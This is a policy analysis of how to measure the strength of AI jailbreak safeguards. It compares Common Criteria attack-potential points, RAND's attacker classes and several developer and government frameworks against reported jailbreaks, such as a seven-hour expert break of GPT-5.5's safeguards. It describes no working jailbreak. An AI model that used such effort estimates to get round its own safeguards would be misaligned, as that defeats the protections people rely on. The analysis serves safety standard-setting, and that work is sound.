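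For each weakness, evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attacker would need. In the 2017 version of the manual, the time score is 0 for an attack that takes up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for one month, 7 for two, 10 for three, 13 for four, 15 for five, 17 for six and 19 for anything longer. The table shows the 2017 points for AISI's seven-hour jailbreak and for a novice who works on one for six months.

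| Factor | Possible points | Expert, seven hours | Novice, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 to 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 if nobody is watching, 10 if he has to avoid bans for months |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 0 | 0 |
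| Total | | 6 | 17 or 27 |

Attacks with fewer than 10 points are "Basic", and a product that one can defeat gets no rating. "Enhanced-Basic" covers 10 to 13 points, "Moderate" 14 to 19 and "High" 20 to 24. The seven-hour jailbreak is therefore Basic. If the expert also needed specialised tools (4 points) and some restricted information from the developer (3), the total would be 13, still two bands below High. The novice's attack is Moderate if nobody is monitoring him and beyond High if he has to avoid bans. Monitoring can therefore add as many points as several months of extra work.

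The scale fits language models badly. Ten minutes and seven hours both score zero for time, so the scale would miss the fortyfold increase that AISI reported, except for any difference in expertise. The points also depend on whether evaluators count calendar time or hours worked. The novice's 520 hours score 17 points if spread over six months at 20 hours a week, but 10 points if completed in three months at 40 hours a week.

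When there are several ways to exploit a weakness, evaluators keep the lowest score, so the expert's 6 points would decide the result and the novice's six months wouldn't count. That makes sense for a stolen smart card, which a thief can take to an expert, and for a jailbreak that an expert might publish. But it understates how well a safeguard holds against a lone plotter who has no expert to ask and can't find a working jailbreak online.

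Evaluators also test a particular configuration of a product, but an AI developer can change its classifiers at any time. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after AISI broke them, so a score for the first version would soon have been out of date. One successful attack may be enough to copy a key from a smart card, while a novice building a weapon has to keep getting answers from the model.

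AI developers could adopt the Common Criteria's reporting rules more easily than its points system. Evaluators must document each test so that another evaluator could repeat it, and report how much testing they did, on which configuration and with what result. A developer could give a regulator the same information in confidence, without publishing a working jailbreak.

### Five classes of thief

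*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes attackers in terms of people, time and money. It covers a different crime, the theft of a model's weights, which are the files that contain what the model has learned. Anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. The report defines five classes of operation that a developer may have to resist. The last column roughly converts these into working hours, taking "several" as three, "years" as two and a working year as 2,000 hours.

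| Class | People | Time | Budget | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 24 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 120 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 5,000 |
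| Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from various relevant professions | One year | Up to $10 million | 200,000 |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | 4 million |

The classes also differ in what attackers already have, from nothing in the lowest class to state infrastructure and access built up over decades in the highest.

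Participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent about 4,720 hours in total, almost as many as the crime syndicate in this table, so the classifiers withstood the third class of attacker if we count total hours. But the syndicate is a team of ten who share their findings, while the bounty's participants averaged 26 hours each, about the same as the amateur. The classifiers withstood only the first class if we count hours per person.

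Patient novices don't fit the table. The part-time plotter imagined earlier would work longer than the opportunistic professional, and Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend up to $30,000, but neither is as skilled as even the amateur thief. Aum spent more on its sarin factory than the fourth class's budget, but lacked people who could run the factory. In RAND's classes, people, time, money and skill all increase together, which is reasonable for cyber operations but not for the attackers in the case histories. A scale for misuse would have to let patience and skill vary separately.

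RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to the ideas behind AI models, which people can pass on in conversation. It matches five levels of security to five levels of attacker and lets the reader choose the level. Developers could likewise state which attackers their jailbreak safeguards are meant to stop, even before anyone agrees on which ones they must.

### What AI rules require

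Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard comes closest to requiring safeguards to withstand sustained effort. It applies to models that could seriously help someone make a mass-casualty weapon. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required such a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Red teaming had to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

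The standard did not define "persistent" or "realistic", so both a seven-hour attempt and Endo's five years might count as persistent. Anthropic could therefore judge a red-team result by its own idea of persistence, and an outsider who disagreed had no figure to cite.

Version 3 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic built it around published risk reports and plans for future safety work, and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Risk reports can give outsiders more evidence about a safeguard, but without the pledge they can be less certain what happens if the safeguard is too weak.

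The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The framework doesn't set an attacker's budget, though OpenAI can define one precisely, as it did when it tested GPT-6 Astra with budgets of up to fifty attempts.

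Under the UK institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, published in February 2025, a developer should instead start by writing down its own requirements, including the outcome it wants to prevent and the attackers it has in mind. It should then collect evidence that the safeguards meet those requirements and plan how to reassess them after release. Clymer and colleagues' safety case shows how a developer could do this in detail. A developer can still choose an attacker who is easy to stop, but the written requirements make that choice visible.

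The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. For most model evaluations, it gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time. One person working full time would put in 160 hours. If that person spent all of them looking for a jailbreak and found none, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that someone similar needs at least 53 hours on average to find one. But the 20 days also have to cover designing the evaluation and analysing the results, so the code guarantees much less than 53 hours. Companies that sign it must also specify which attackers they want to keep from stealing their models, and the same requirement could equally apply to jailbreaks.

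The draft guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last revised in January 2025, takes a similar approach to the UK institute's. It recommends that developers profile likely attackers and manage the risk from each, but sets no number of hours of attacker effort that safeguards must withstand.

| Document | Attacker | Budget | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
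| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (October 2024) | Attackers with "realistic" resources | No figure | No figure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Malicious users in general | No figure | No figure |
| UK principles (February 2025) | The developer specifies | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Unspecified for jailbreaks | No figure | 20 business days, as an example for evaluations in general |
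| NIST draft (January 2025) | The developer specifies | The developer decides | The developer decides |

These bodies had some reason to avoid a number. As in the case of the plotter with 120 hours to spare, the required delay depends on how quickly a model lets him finish the weapon, so a single figure in a law or policy could be too low for one model and needlessly high for another. That is a reason to set the number separately for each model, which a developer could do in the report it publishes at release.

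### A list of attacks instead of a budget

Timm and colleagues' Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published by FAR.AI in July 2026, requires that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of a set of common jailbreaks reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues do not estimate how long attackers will persist, and they consider it hard to say how strong a safeguard must be but easier to say what is plainly too weak. A developer can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

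A model that fails the standard has weaker protection than the industry knows how to provide, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list. The list does not yet include attacks that adapt to a model's replies, as a tool like AISI's automated technique can. Timm and colleagues intend to add such attacks in later versions.

Developers can also train against a known list. Timm and colleagues consider this an advantage, because weaknesses that are easy to find with such a list are also easy to patch. Blocking the general techniques would take away the methods novices are most likely to copy, but blocking only the exact combinations that FAR.AI tests would improve the scores without making the models much safer. FAR.AI can make such narrow patching harder by drawing new combinations for each test from the more than 100 million available.

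Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, published after Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, grades jailbreaks rather than models. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond his existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily he can turn it into an attack, and how easily he can obtain it. They add up the scores to get a level, which they may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is automatically assigned level 0.

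The last two scores separate the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of using it, which the seven-hour figure doesn't do. A published jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero, though its other scores can still make it severe. But attackers in the third of RAND's classes can do months of specialist work, and the discoverability score rises to its maximum as soon as someone publishes the method.

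A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential also scores zero, even if the reporter found it in ten minutes and a malicious user might find it just as fast. The score would be more informative if graders recorded secrecy and search time separately, because a leak can end the secrecy overnight without changing the search time.

Severity on this scale also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw first would have been severe at the time, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a biology jailbreak of the best closed model would become less severe if open-weight models caught up.

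### For and against a published number of hours

The AI Security Institute argues that thresholds tied to a level of risk would make model release decisions transparent. A published number of hours would also let customers and governments compare companies, as the rating on a safe lets a buyer compare manufacturers. If a developer had promised that its biological safeguards would withstand an expert for 100 hours, a seven-hour jailbreak would clearly break the promise. Under a standard of "persistent attempts", the developer can argue that its safeguards worked as intended.

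A developer under pressure to reach a required time can also inflate its result. Suppose experts need 40 hours on average to break a safeguard, with the same chance of success in every hour. If the developer commissions five independent tests and publishes only the longest, the published time will average about 91 hours, although the shortest will average only eight. The developer could also hire slower testers, or patch whatever its regular testers tend to try. Registering every test in advance would prevent selective publication, and letting someone else choose the testers would make the other two methods harder.

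A safeguard's rating in hours also goes out of date faster than a safe's rating, because a new jailbreaking tool can reach attackers everywhere within a day, while a burglar with a better saw still has to carry it to the safe. The developer therefore has to date the rating and repeat the test when a new technique appears.

The most serious objection is that the result depends on who does the testing, as the conflicting results for GPT-5.5 showed. People who test safes reduce this problem by using a fixed set of tools and giving every tester the blueprints. People who test AI safeguards could standardise the questions, grading and access in the same way, but nobody can standardise the ideas that a good red teamer has. Having several testers of known skill work separately on the same model would at least show how much the time needed to break its safeguards varies.

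Publishing the number would also tell attackers which model to try. This objection is weaker for models that are already easy to break, because attackers who try several models will soon find that out themselves. It is stronger for a newly discovered weakness, which a developer can reasonably keep quiet until a patch is ready. After that, withholding the number mainly protects the developer from comparison with its competitors.
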